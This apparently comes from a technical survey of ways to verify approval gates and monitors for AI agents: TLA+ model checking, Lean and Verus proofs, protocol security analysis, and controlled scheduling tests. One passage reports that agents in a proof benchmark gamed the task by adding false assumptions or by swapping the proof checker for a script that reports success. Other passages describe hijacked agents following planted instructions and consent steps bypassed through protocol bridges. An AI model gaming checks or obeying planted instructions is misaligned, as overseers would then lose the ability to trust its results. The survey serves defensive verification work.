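The largest search took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. To save memory, TLC stores a short fingerprint of each state, so it can skip a state whose fingerprint matches another state's. TLC estimated a 0.18% probability that this happened.

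### The late rejection

Model checking found a fault in SoundGate that earlier testing had missed. The fault appears when a manager approves a held refund, the gate releases it, and a second decision then rejects it. The faulty version recorded the rejection, which put the refund in both the released and rejected sets and violated line (1) of the invariant.

The fault would not have caused another payment, because the gate would still have refused a new submission as a duplicate. But an operator reading the gate's records could have found a refund marked as rejected that the customer had received. In the corrected version, the gate refuses any decision about an effect that it has already released.

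Late rejections can easily occur in practice. To stop requests from waiting forever, Khan suggests a separate watchdog program that rejects any request still undecided after a time limit. The watchdog can send its rejection just as a manager approves the request. Adding the watchdog requires no new safety check, because the next-state relation already allows any decision at any time, whoever makes it.

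### Why a proof is still useful

A completed search of four runs doesn't rule out a fault that needs five. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) can check a proof that covers any number of runs and keys. The proof has two parts:

- The invariant is true in the initial state.
- If the invariant is true in some state, it is still true after any step that the next-state relation allows.

By induction, the invariant is then true in every reachable state. TLAPS splits the argument into small *proof obligations* and passes them to automated provers. For SoundGate, the provers succeeded on all 68 obligations.

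The second part applies to every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the gate can never reach. Suppose we try to prove only line (1), that no effect is both released and rejected. A state in which a refund is both held and released satisfies line (1), but if the manager then rejects the refund, it becomes both released and rejected. The gate never reaches the first state, but line (1) alone doesn't exclude it, so the proof fails. Adding line (2) excludes that state, and the proof succeeds.

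A counterexample trace from TLC shows a real fault in the specified design, while a failed proof may reveal a fault or may only mean that the invariant is too weak. It makes sense to search first and attempt the proof once the search finds nothing, because a counterexample is easier to understand than an unproved obligation.

Finding an invariant strong enough for an induction is often the hardest part of a proof. Cheng and colleagues gave AI agents 70 properties from 12 specifications of real systems and asked them for complete proofs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. With the same tools, agents proved all the properties of several database logging protocols that engineers had only model-checked, so such proofs are becoming easier to produce. Some agents cheated, for instance by adding a false assumption from which anything follows, or by replacing the proof checker with a script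 that reported success. The benchmark blocks both tricks, but anyone who relies on a proof should still read its assumptions and the exact statement it proves.

### Taking the model's results to running software

A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so the code needs its own evidence. Two projects derive tests for real implementations from TLA+ models.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, study protocols that agents use to call tools and delegate work, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They first extract the requirements from a protocol's documents (37 for MCP) and note whether each is mandatory or only recommended. They then turn the requirements into a TLA+ model that separates the protocol's own steps from outside events and from an attacker's actions. TLC checks each security principle separately, so that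 one violation doesn't hide the others. When TLC finds a counterexample, an adapter translates its steps into calls to a real implementation and checks whether the violation also occurs there.

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against 11 principles and found 33 violations in the specifications. Many of these occur because the protocol doesn't require what the principle does. For example, MCP only recommends that users consent to tool calls, so a product without an approval prompt violates the consent principle but not the protocol. Zheng and Zhang label these cases separately from violations of a protocol's own requirements, and use another label for false alarms caused by an unsupported assumption in the model.

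They also combined protocols through a shared bridge and found violations of 20 of 21 invariants. In one pattern, an operation that needs consent under one protocol goes through another that has no consent step. This is a failure of complete mediation, and checking each protocol separately would not reveal it. But no protocol specifies how a bridge must behave, so the result shows only what the specifications allow. A particular bridge may have its own safeguards.

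AgentRFC's evidence from real implementations is less clear. Its introduction reports 42 tests that confirmed violations in running software, but its discussion describes this testing as ongoing and defers the findings until affected developers have had time to respond. For now, the paper is better evidence that the method works in principle than it is about any particular product.

In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) creates tests from the intended behaviour instead of from violations. The protocol's gate gives each request a risk score based on the requested operation and the agent's recent history. By default, it approves requests that score up to 39, sends those from 40 to 69 for human review and denies the rest. Fernandez turned the rules into 73 digitally signed test cases, each pairing a request with the expected result, and five sequences of two to four requests. In one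 sequence, three denials within ten minutes must trigger a temporary block. Other developers can run the same cases against their own implementations.

Replaying a counterexample can confirm a specific fault, but it produces a test only when the model contains a violation. Fernandez's cases can also catch an implementation that departs from a correct design, but only in the situations someone chose to include. The five sequences send requests one after another, so they can't reveal a fault that needs two requests at the same time.

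### What the model leaves out

Some invariants are true only because of how the model defines its terms. One of Fernandez's invariants requires every approved request to score at most 39, but the model defines approval as a score below 40, so TLC could never find a violation. Fernandez acknowledges that another, which requires equal requests to receive equal scores, also holds by construction in the basic model. The extended model adds less trivial properties, such as the rule that a temporary block overrides a low risk score.

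A model's size limits can also cause violations that don't reflect a fault in the protocol. Fernandez ran the extended model with two agents and room for six requests in total. The model includes a rule that an agent making too many requests is eventually denied, with the threshold set at four. TLC reported a violation but ran out of memory before it could print the trace. Fernandez explains that each agent could make three requests, which filled the log before either reached the threshold.

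Fernandez then raised the limit to 11 requests and checked only the safety invariants. That search examined 4,294,930,695 distinct states in 10.5 hours without finding a violation, but it was only partial because the disk filled up. Khan's search covered 729 states and was complete for a model of that size.

Khan's results, like the barrier contract, cover only safety properties. To show that every held refund eventually gets a decision, the specification would need a *fairness* assumption, such as that a manager or watchdog eventually responds to each request. Fernandez checked liveness for a single agent, assuming that time keeps advancing and that the gate eventually processes waiting requests.

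A more serious gap for concurrent software is that a specification may combine several operations of the real program into one step. Suppose a gate enforces a limit of $500 a day, and two requests for $300 arrive together. If the specification reads the total, decides and updates it in a single step, the second request always fails. If the real program reads the total first and updates it later, both requests can read zero, and the gate releases $600. TLC can find this fault only if the specification reads and updates the total in separate steps. Fernandez's model evaluates a request and records it in one step, while the published code for running the test cases does so in several. Fernandez explicitly assumes that updates are atomic, meaning that no other operation can come between their parts. Ferrando likewise requires the check and the release to be atomic when operations run concurrently,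 and notes that an ordered log of events isn't enough.

The simplified gate above also has no step for the tool sending the money, so it can't represent a released payment that goes out after the operator has seen the cancellation. If we added a step Perform(r, k), which the tool can take once the gate has released the effect, TLC would find this violation of the stop clause in three steps: Submit, Cancel, Perform. The original invariant holds throughout this trace because it describes only the gate's records, not the payment.

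## Proofs about the gate's code, and the link from model to program

A programmer can introduce a fault while turning a gate's specification into the program that an operator runs. One way to reduce this risk is to run the same functions that the proofs cover. Another is to prove a separate model correct and test the program against it. Both approaches leave parts of the system unproved.

### What a proof checker establishes

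A proof checker takes a precise statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of a fixed logic. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. It represents a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so checking a proof resembles checking that a program never adds a number to a date. A small component called the kernel checks each proof, so users don't need to trust the person or language model that wrote it. Verus similarly checks programs written in Rust. The developer states what each function requires and guarantees, and Verus passes the resulting conditions to an automated solver.

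An accepted proof applies only to the objects its statement defines. If a model represents a payment as an entry in a list, a theorem about the model is about lists, and it applies to real payments only if the program adds an entry for every payment it makes.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a theorem of this kind for agents that test websites for security flaws. Their contracts set the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden actions, the budgets and where findings may go. One example allows up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, the web's methods for reading a page. If a page redirects the agent to example-corp.com, the monitor blocks the next request, whether the agent is simply following the redirect or obeying an attacker's planted instructions.

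An event is admissible if it meets every clause of the contract, given the events so far. Theorem 6.5 states that for any finite sequence of proposed events, the events that the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. The proof is a short induction:

- Before the first event, there is nothing that could violate the contract.
- Suppose the events admitted so far satisfy the contract. If the monitor refuses the next event, the history stays the same. If the monitor allows it, the event is admissible given that history, so the longer history also satisfies the contract.

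The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so the theorem also covers a hijacked one. To apply it to a real system, David and colleagues assume that the monitor receives a correctly described event for every effect of the kinds they model before the effect happens, and that no effect can happen after a refusal. For the rule about findings, the event must also list every disclosure the contract is meant to control. Lean checks none of these assumptions, and the paper does not implement a monitor.

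The monitor's location can determine whether the assumptions are true. Web traffic is usually encrypted before it reaches the operating system's kernel, so a monitor there can read a request's destination but not its method, such as GET or POST. It can therefore enforce the list of targets but not the rule about methods. A web proxy that handles the unencrypted request can enforce both.

A theorem can be checked in Lean and still establish very little. Another result in the paper characterises the behaviours that a monitor can enforce. It assumes that every enforceable behaviour has two particular properties and that every behaviour with those properties is enforceable, then concludes that the two descriptions are equivalent. David and colleagues call this a schema and leave both assumptions for the user to prove, but a reader who knew only that it was checked in Lean could mistake it for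 a discovery.

### Verified functions in the running gate

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, write the core of the gate in Lean and compile it, so many of their proofs concern functions that decide live calls. In their main example, an agent must send the public fields of a confidential report to Alice, once. The agent refers to stored results by *handles*, so it cannot submit the confidential text while claiming that it is the public summary. A call to send the e-mail goes through these steps:

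1. The agent proposes the call, with one handle for the body and one for the recipient.
2. A Python program forwards the call to the Lean process.
3. Lean checks that the body is public and came from the tool that removes private fields, and that the recipient is the address the directory returned for Alice. It also checks that the user's permissions and the application's own limits each have a send left.
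4. If every check passes, Lean uses up one send on each list, along with the approval if the call needs one.
5. Python then calls the mail tool and reports the result to Lean.

A refused call doesn't use up any quota, but the gate doesn't restore quota for a call that fails after step 4. Suppose the mail server accepts the message but its reply is lost. If the gate restored the quota, the agent could e-mail Alice twice. Deducting the quota first limits the agent to one attempt, but sometimes Alice receives nothing and the application has to grant a new send.

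Theorem 9.1 covers approvals for one exact call. It assumes that:

- only trusted code issues approvals
- stored values never change
- an approval matches only the identical operation and arguments
- every protected call goes through the gate
- the gate handles calls and new approvals one at a time.

Under these assumptions, every protected call that reaches a tool has passed the other checks and used up a matching approval from the same task. No approval covers two calls, even if the tool fails. The proof is again by induction. Issuing an approval only adds a new one, only an allowed call marks one as used, and no step makes a used approval available again. The theorem applies only to calls leaving the gate, so it doesn't rule out a mail server delivering one request twice.

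A lock in the Python code stops a second call from starting until Lean has processed the first call's result. This prevents a race in which two requests read the same daily total and both pass. The lock also stops tools behind the gate from running concurrently, and it is unverified.

Operators also change policies, and making a policy more permissive can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the policy lists the permission for B first. The gate counts each deletion against the first matching permission with quota left. If an operator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the gate then blocks the deletion of B, though it would allow a second deletion of A.

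Theorem 7.1 gives conditions under which a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy admitted. It covers raising quotas, adding permissions at the end of the list, and reordering permissions that never match the same call. It assumes that calls run one at a time, that the tools and the rest of the configuration stay the same, and that services, content scanners and reviewers respond identically under both policies. Lean can check some other changes by following the old and new counters together. In a test on 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the required tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. Preserving tasks does not guarantee safety, since raising the report's send quota to two preserves every task but also permits a second e-mail.

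The checks also certified a real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised a free quota from five messages to ten. When Shivakumar and colleagues ran Dyad's own functions, they found that Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a time. Their model includes neither the refund nor the reset, so the result covers only successful messages within one quota period.

### Where Agenra's proofs stop

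Some of Agenra's proofs cover deployed functions, including those that charge permissions, use up approvals and trace where a value came from. Others cover companion models. For instance, one general proof about permissions replaces all the remaining checks with a single yes-or-no condition. Shivakumar and colleagues state that none of the proofs verifies the complete integration.

Python still translates the policy, carries messages to and from Lean, and has to run exactly the call that Lean checked. A framework's code could log a refusal and then run the tool anyway, and every theorem would still be true. The guarantee also depends on the Lean compiler and on the declarations of what each tool does. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the gate allowed an undeclared deletion.

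The policy itself also had a gap. Its original version required the e-mail's body to be public but did not say which tool had to produce it. When the researchers replayed calls recorded from live agents, the verified gate admitted five that a hand-written guard refused. Adding the missing rule blocked all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways of ordering the work.

Verified code is slower here, but the added delay is too small to be much of a reason against using it. Tasks of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds with an equivalent gate in Python.

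### A proof with every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each call is safe. The gate, called the Airlock, works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send a family's passport only to the consulate. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send the passport elsewhere, it would have to prove a false statement, so a sound checker will reject any proof it offers.

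Let C be the contract's constraints and D the model of a tool, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. The agent must prove the following for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

(some s′ has D(i, s, s′)) and (for every s′, D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The second part requires every possible outcome to respect the contract. The first part is needed because, if the model listed no outcomes for a call, "every outcome is within budget" would automatically be true. The full condition also allows for a limited number of the Airlock's own maintenance steps between when the agent sees the state and when the call runs.

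Theorem 1 states that C holds at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever the agent requests. It has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can pass through, including states caused by outsiders while it runs.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies C and preserves C whenever it runs.
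- The Airlock follows its algorithm, which performs one operation at a time and runs exactly the call whose proof it accepted, at most once.

If other code changed the input from €90 to €900 after the check, the last assumption would fail. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply to the €90 booking rather than the €900 one.

C describes the Airlock's records, so an unrecorded hotel fee could push spending over the budget without violating C. To reach a conclusion about the world, Theorem 3 also assumes *fidelity* (the records always describe the world correctly) and *adequacy* (any world described by compliant records is safe). Theorem 5 extends the result to every agent by adding *isolation*, the assumption that the agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. Without isolation, the tool models would have to cover everything the agent might do by other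 means.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theory in Lean but have not yet evaluated it in practical use. It is still unclear whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough, which matters because an agent can't make even a safe booking until it has proved the booking safe.

### Testing the Rust code against its model

SoundGate's core is a Rust program, but Khan used Verus to verify a separate model whose steps mirror the program line by line. Verus accepted all 11 items, which establish that the model holds a gated effect until someone approves it, never releases a rejected effect or the same effect twice, and releases nothing from a cancelled run. The proof does not cover the standard Rust collections in which the real program stores its records.

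Khan also tried to check the program directly with Kani, a model checker for Rust. The attempt failed because the internals of those collections overwhelmed the search before it reached the gate's own logic. Khan therefore turned the Verus model into an executable program, gave it and the real gate the same random operations, and compared their verdicts and records after each operation. The test ran 12 million operations in 200,000 sequences, with eight runs and six keys per run, and found no difference.

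A standard calculation, the *rule of three*, turns this result into a bound. Let p be the probability that a random operation makes the program and the model disagree. If operations are independent, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

This falls below 5% when np exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at most 3/n, or 2.5 in 10 million for n = 12,000,000. Operations in the same sequence are not independent, since each acts on the records left by earlier ones. Counting whole sequences avoids this problem and gives a bound of 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000, on the probability that a random sequence contains any disagreement.

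Both bounds apply only to operations sampled the way the test sampled them. A fault that needs a ninth run could not have appeared in the test, however often it would appear in use. A real runtime might resubmit one refund thousands of times, and a hijacked agent could choose its sequence deliberately. Even for the tested distribution, the bound allows frequent disagreements under heavy load. Khan reports that SoundGate can sustain about 12,000 admissions a second while saving its records to disk. At that rate, a disagreement probability of 2.5 in 10 million would mean one disagreement every five and a half minutes on average.

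For a very small system, Khan compared the program with the model on every transition instead of sampling. The system has two runs with two keys each, and 729 reachable states. The gate has 20 possible operations: eight submissions (two runs, two keys, marked for approval or not), eight decisions, two cancellations and two closures. The program and the model agreed on all 729 × 20 = 14,580 transitions. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about probabilities, but it can't rule out a fault that requires a third run.

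To test whether the comparison would detect differences, Khan planted five faults in the gate, such as swapping the release and reject verdicts, reversing the duplicate check, and changing "cancelled or closed" to "cancelled and closed". The complete comparison caught four. It missed the fifth because that fault altered a line that no sequence of operations can reach, since cancelling a run also drops its held effects.

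Khan reports that Loom, a tool for testing concurrent Rust code, caught the fifth fault when a decision raced a cancellation. This is puzzling because Khan also says that a lock makes each operation run alone. A race between a decision and a cancellation should then have the same result as running them one after the other, and neither order reaches the altered line.

Comparing the program with the model can't reveal a mistake that both contain, and a model that mirrors the code line by line can easily copy the code's mistakes. A different random test found the double release described in the previous section by checking directly that the gate never releases the same effect twice. The TLA+ search found the late rejection, and Verus independently flagged the same transition.

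### Do the proofs only restate the rules?

The theorems in Alignment Contracts follow almost directly from its definitions. The monitor allows an event exactly when the event is admissible, and a history satisfies the contract exactly when every event in it was admissible. The induction confirms that checking events one at a time is enough, but the paper's explicit list of what a deployment has to guarantee is more useful.

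The objection is weaker against SoundGate because its rules describe single steps, while its properties describe whole histories. The rules "hold a marked effect", "release an unmarked one" and "release whatever the manager approves" all sound reasonable, but together they allowed a double release. Khan answers the objection by pointing to defects like this. Such defects are a good reason to state the properties precisely, but a less direct reason to prove them, because random testing and the TLA+ search were enough to find these defects. The proof adds coverage of sequences that nobody has run.

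Agenra's theorem about policy changes is the clearest counterexample to the objection. It compares two policies across every possible sequence of calls. The file-deletion example shows that reading the rules one by one can be misleading.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that a proof assumes to work but does not verify. For SoundGate, it includes the Rust compiler and standard library, the code that reads and writes messages, the operating system, and the program that compares the gate with its model. Khan argues that most faults in these parts would delay or lose a request, which leaves the effect unreleased. The two exceptions are that the message code could corrupt a verdict, and that a collection could return the wrong result when checked for an effect. Khan also sent the running gate 180,000 malformed inputs, including forged approvals and incomplete messages, and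 none of them produced a release.

A small trusted base is easier to inspect, but in all four systems the guarantee depends on more than the gate's own code. Effects must also reach the gate, and the tool must do what the gate approved.

| System | What its authors prove | What they test | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues | Deployed Lean functions charge permissions correctly and use each approval at most once; certified policy changes preserve existing tasks | 51 policy changes, with replays on working tools | Calls run one at a time, Python runs the call that Lean checked, and tool declarations are correct |
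| Alignment Contracts, by David and colleagues | Every history that the model monitor admits satisfies the contract | No implementation | Every modelled effect reaches the monitor beforehand as a correct event, and none happens after a refusal |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues | The constraints hold throughout the contract, for any agent and any requests | No practical evaluation yet | The checker is sound, the tool models are complete, the Airlock runs as specified, the agent is isolated, and compliant records imply a safe world |
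| SoundGate, by Khan | The Verus model satisfies four admission properties | The Rust code against the model, on 12 million random operations and all 14,580 transitions of a small system; five planted faults | Every effect waits for the gate's release, and the compiler, standard library and operating system work |

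## Deterministic simulation and controlled scheduling of asynchronous code

Most of an agent runtime is ordinary asynchronous code, usually too large to fully specify or prove correct. Testers can instead run the real code and control which task runs next. This lets them try task orders that would rarely occur by chance and repeat any run that goes wrong.

### Why repeated runs miss races

A test can run a thousand times and still cover only a few task orders. According to DBOS's *Async Python is Secretly Deterministic*, asyncio starts new tasks in the order the program created them, and the order after that depends on what each task is doing. If a test replaces slow services with instant fakes, little varies between runs, so the tasks tend to follow the same order every time.

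seedloop, an experimental testing library for asyncio, comes with a demonstration in which one task can use a value before another has marked it as ready. On the standard event loop, all 50 runs gave the correct result. When seedloop shuffled the tasks that were ready to run, 508 of 1,000 runs went wrong.

Programmers often look for races by *stress testing*, repeating a test under heavy load. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, point out that this relies on chaotic noise in the system, which makes some execution orders more likely than others and any failure hard to reproduce. Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues (2008), in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, observe that even adding a debugging statement can make a race much rarer.

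Musuvathi and colleagues distinguish two reasons a program behaves differently from run to run. *Input nondeterminism* comes from values the environment supplies, and *interleaving nondeterminism* comes from the order and timing of tasks. An agent has plenty of both, and the model's replies count as inputs. A test for races therefore has to hold those replies fixed while it varies the order of tasks, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that current testing frameworks give limited support for controlling or replaying the random parts of an agent's run.

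### Taking control of the schedule

Musuvathi and colleagues built CHESS, a tool that controls the order in which a program's threads and asynchronous callbacks run. It works in four steps:

1. *Intercept.* A thin layer sits between the program and the system functions for locks, threads and timers, so CHESS gains control whenever a task might pause or wake another.
2. *Choose.* CHESS lets one task run at a time and picks the next from those that can continue.
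3. *Record.* It writes each choice to disk.
4. *Replay.* To repeat a run, it starts the program from the same initial state and makes the same choices.

CHESS also records the current time, random numbers and error codes that the program receives, but not the contents of files. If a test reads a file that has changed since the recording, the replay may take a different path.

Musuvathi and colleagues' first case is a library for asynchronous programming. One of its nightly tests hung after months without a failure, although the test suite repeated each test hundreds to millions of times a night. CHESS found the hang in just over twenty seconds, after 6,737 interleavings, and could then reproduce it immediately.

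This happened because the code did not mark a cancellation as in progress. One worker had registered to process a set of tasks when a second worker began to cancel them. Without the mark, the first worker resumed and processed the tasks anyway. An agent runtime with the same fault could send a refund after the operator had stopped the run.

### Trying every order that matters

TLC keeps a record of the states it has visited, but the full state of a running program is usually too large to store and compare. *Stateless model checking* avoids storing states by rerunning the program from the start for each new schedule. The number of schedules grows quickly with the number of steps. Two threads of three steps each have 20 possible interleavings, and two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 (*DPOR*, in the documentation for Frontrun, a Python testing library).

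*Partial-order reduction* cuts this number by running only one order from each group of equivalent orders. Two orders are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring steps that don't affect each other. In the refund example, only the relative order of the verdict (V) and the payment (P) matters. The ten interleavings therefore form two groups, six bad and four safe, so two runs are enough.

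The reduction depends on what the tool can observe. If the refund code never reads the verdict, a tool that tracks shared variables finds no conflict between V and P, and it may run only one of the ten orders. The test has to create the conflict, for instance by making both steps write to the same log. If all five steps write to that log, the tool has to treat all ten orders as different, and the reduction eliminates none of them.

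CHESS also limits *preemptions*, which are switches away from a task that could have continued. It tries schedules with few preemptions first, because a few in the right places are enough to expose many bugs. Asyncio switches tasks only when the running task pauses, so asyncio code has far fewer possible switch points than threaded code.

Loom does a reduced exhaustive search for Rust programs. It also considers which of one thread's writes another thread may see, since writes can become visible out of order. Khan used three Loom models to test SoundGate's deployed code with two threads competing for the lock around the gate, and all three passed. When two decisions about the same held effect raced, exactly one released it and the gate refused the other as a duplicate. When a cancellation raced a resubmission from a leftover task, the gate always refused the resubmission. Reusing a key in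 a different run never caused a wrongful refusal.

Khan chose exhaustive search over random sampling because the shared part of the gate is small. If two threads each make one call under the lock, the calls can happen in only two orders.

According to its documentation, Loom can miss some executions that Rust's memory rules allow, and it can raise false alarms about the strictest kind of atomic operation. These limitations should matter little for SoundGate's core, because its only shared data is behind an ordinary lock.

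### Random search with a known chance of success

For larger programs, the scheduler can pick orders at random, but flipping a coin at each step to choose the next task rarely exposes some faults. Suppose the refund task needs 20 steps to reach and make the payment, while the policy check needs three to record its verdict. The payment comes first only if the refund task gets 20 turns before the check gets three. With a fair coin, this happens in about one in 16,500 runs.

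Burckhardt and colleagues' method, *probabilistic concurrency testing* (PCT), instead gives each task a random priority and always runs the highest-priority task that can continue. In the refund example, the refund task has the higher priority in half of all runs. In those runs, it pays before the check starts, however many steps the payment takes.

Some faults occur only if a task stops partway. Suppose the payment now waits for the verdict, but the refund task checks for a cancellation only once, when it receives its plan (R). Let C be the moment when the operator's screen shows "cancelled". Inserting C at every possible position in the four safe orders gives 24 orders.

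| Position of C | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before R | 10 | The refund task notices the cancellation and does not pay |
| Between R and P | 10 | The refund goes out after the screen shows "cancelled" |
| After P | 4 | The refund had already gone out |

The fault needs two ordering constraints, R before C and C before P. Burckhardt and colleagues define the *depth* of a concurrency fault as the smallest number of such constraints sufficient to trigger it, so this fault has depth 2. The original fault, in which the payment comes before the verdict, has depth 1.

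To find faults of depth d, PCT also picks d − 1 random steps in the run. When a task reaches one of them, its priority drops below all the initial priorities. In a program that creates at most n tasks and takes at most k steps, each run finds a given fault of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The late cancellation occurs if the operator's task starts with the lowest priority, so that the refund task reads the cancellation flag first, and the refund task then loses its priority before it pays. The operator's task starts with the lowest priority with probability 1/n, and the chance of picking one particular step for the refund task to lose its priority is 1/k.

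Suppose the runtime has three tasks (the check, the refund and the operator) and takes 50 steps. With d = 2, the probability is at least 1/(3 × 50) = 1/150 per run. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, we need r runs such that

(1 − 1/150)ʳ ≤ 0.05

which gives r ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(149/150) ≈ 447.9, or 448 runs. A fault of depth 3 would have a bound of 1/7,500 and need about 22,500 runs.

These figures don't depend on how often the fault occurs in production, because the scheduler ignores real timing. But they apply only to faults that the chosen inputs can trigger. If this test could trigger such a fault, 448 runs would probably have exposed it. A clean result doesn't mean that the program is correct with 95% probability.

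The bound describes the worst case, and PCT often does better in practice because several steps can expose the same fault. Burckhardt and colleagues ran PCT on released versions of Mozilla and Internet Explorer and found a previously unknown bug in each.

AWS Labs' *Shuttle* brings PCT and other random methods to Rust. Its developers accept that a passing test proves nothing about untried schedules because this approach lets Shuttle handle much larger tests than Loom can.

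The best evidence that ordinary tests miss races comes from Java. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,664 existing tests from Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava under Fray, a controlled scheduler. They found 18 distinct concurrency bugs, which made 371 of the tests fail under particular schedules. The tests already included the necessary inputs and assertions but had mostly not run under the schedules that expose the bugs. Fray adds its own locks alongside the program's instead of replacing them, so it can test existing programs without changes to their source. It can repeat a schedule exactly only if the program doesn't depend on timers or other inputs that Fray doesn't control.

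Random search still struggles when several constraints must hold within a narrow window. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a race in Firefox that can leave a flag wrongly set to false, so that the browser skips a memory bounds check and crashes. In the paper's system, an AI agent reads the code, guesses which few events must happen in which order, and passes these constraints to a scheduler that tries to enforce them. The system found six previously unknown bugs in real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them.

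REINS looks for crashes, hangs and failed assertions, and does not yet cover errors that silently produce a wrong result. A refund that goes out before its verdict is such an error, so the tester has to write an assertion to detect it.

### Simulating a whole system

Even when the order of tasks is controlled, a program that depends on real clocks, networks and disks can behave differently from run to run. *Deterministic simulation* replaces these with simulated versions and derives every random choice from a starting number, the *seed*. The same code with the same seed then produces the same run.

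The database FoundationDB is an early and extensive example of deterministic simulation. According to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, its developers run an entire cluster of simulated machines in a single-threaded process, where drives fill up, connections fail and machines reboot. They run tens of thousands of simulations a night and estimate that they have simulated the equivalent of about a trillion CPU-hours. In one of their most effective scenarios, the simulator stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them in a different random order.

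Simulated time lets tests skip long waits. When no task can run, the simulator moves its clock to the next timer, so a test of a 30-minute approval timeout can finish in milliseconds.

TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a similar simulator for a financial database. It runs the real consensus and storage code and checks safety and liveness invariants throughout each run. Checking throughout the run also matters for a gate, because if a refund goes out during an approval pause and the manager then approves it, the final records look correct. Only a check at the moment of payment reveals the fault.

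FoundationDB's developers use a programming language tightly integrated with their simulator, and TigerBeetle's design makes its replicas deterministic. Most agent runtimes lack these advantages, so a team that adds simulation to an existing agent framework first has to find every place where the framework reads the time, draws a random number or contacts the outside world.

### The refund test

To test an agent runtime, the tester first replaces the model with a *scripted provider*, a small program that returns prepared replies. In the refund test, the provider always requests the same refund. The tester must also replace everything else that can affect the order in which operations run.

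| Part of the system | Substitute in the test | What the test varies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scripted provider | Nothing in this test; other scripts can request several tools at once |
| Event loop | Controlled event loop | Which ready task runs next |
| Clock | Simulated clock | When timeouts fire |
| Policy service and manager | Stubs | The verdict, the decision and when each arrives |
| Payment service | Stub that logs every payment | How long the call takes before and after the payment |
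| Operator | Scripted task | Whether and when to cancel |

The test then works as follows:

```
For each seed:
    choose the verdict, the decision, the delays and any cancellation
    start the runtime with the scripted provider
    while a task can run or a timer is pending:
        if no task can run, move the clock to the next timer
        run one ready task, chosen by the seed, until it pauses

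    at every payment x, check immediately that:
        (1) the policy check and the manager have approved x
        (2) no approval request in this run is still waiting
        (3) x has not been paid before
        (4) the operator has not seen "cancelled"
```

The original refund agent fails check (1) on any seed that puts the payment before the verdict. The version that looks for a cancellation only once fails check (4) in the orderings with C between R and P. It could look again immediately before paying, with no pause in between, but if the runtime has to open a network connection first, the task may pause there and the operator may cancel during that pause. The payment stub should include such a delay before it logs the payment, or the test will miss this fault.

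The simulation must also vary the delays. If the policy stub always answers before the payment code starts in simulated time, the verdict comes before the payment under every seed, however the scheduler shuffles the ready tasks.

A runtime that never pays anyone passes all four checks, so in some runs the test should approve the refund, let every service respond, and fail if the payment doesn't arrive. *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes a similar problem at TigerBeetle. Injecting faults at random throughout a run is good for checking safety but doesn't check every liveness property, so the developers added a separate mode for liveness.

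### Scripted providers in practice

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of this general kind for Crewroom, a desktop agent runtime that Joshi built. A scripted provider returns complete, broken or missing replies, and a fake clock lets minutes of retries run in milliseconds. Joshi requires three runs of the same code to produce identical recordings before anyone relies on them.

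To check that the tests can fail, Joshi plants one-line mistakes in a throwaway copy of the code. A good one for the refund test is replacing `await check()` with `asyncio.create_task(check())`, which starts the check without waiting for it. If no seed produces a failure after that change, the test isn't exploring the execution orders that matter.

Crewroom communicates with models through four message formats, each with its own code path. Joshi wrote 150 fault scenarios and argues that each should run on every path, for a total of 600 runs. There are actually 187 runs, split across the four paths as 114, 47, 22 and 4. Because the least tested path gets only 4 of the 150 scenarios, a mistake in how it handles broken replies could easily go unnoticed.

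Joshi also lists ways supposedly identical runs can differ, such as time zone differences at midnight and tool servers that race the first request. When tools run in parallel, Joshi recommends storing their results by call identifier, because the order of completion changes from run to run. This keeps recordings stable but doesn't preserve which call finished first, so a test for races also needs a log of events in the order they happened.

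Joshi's method mainly varies the model's replies and the faults, and does not systematically search the possible task orders. The evidence comes from one runtime, which its own developer assessed. Joshi reports cases where unit tests passed but the installed application was wrong, including one where the fake clock had hidden a real wait.

### Recorded replies

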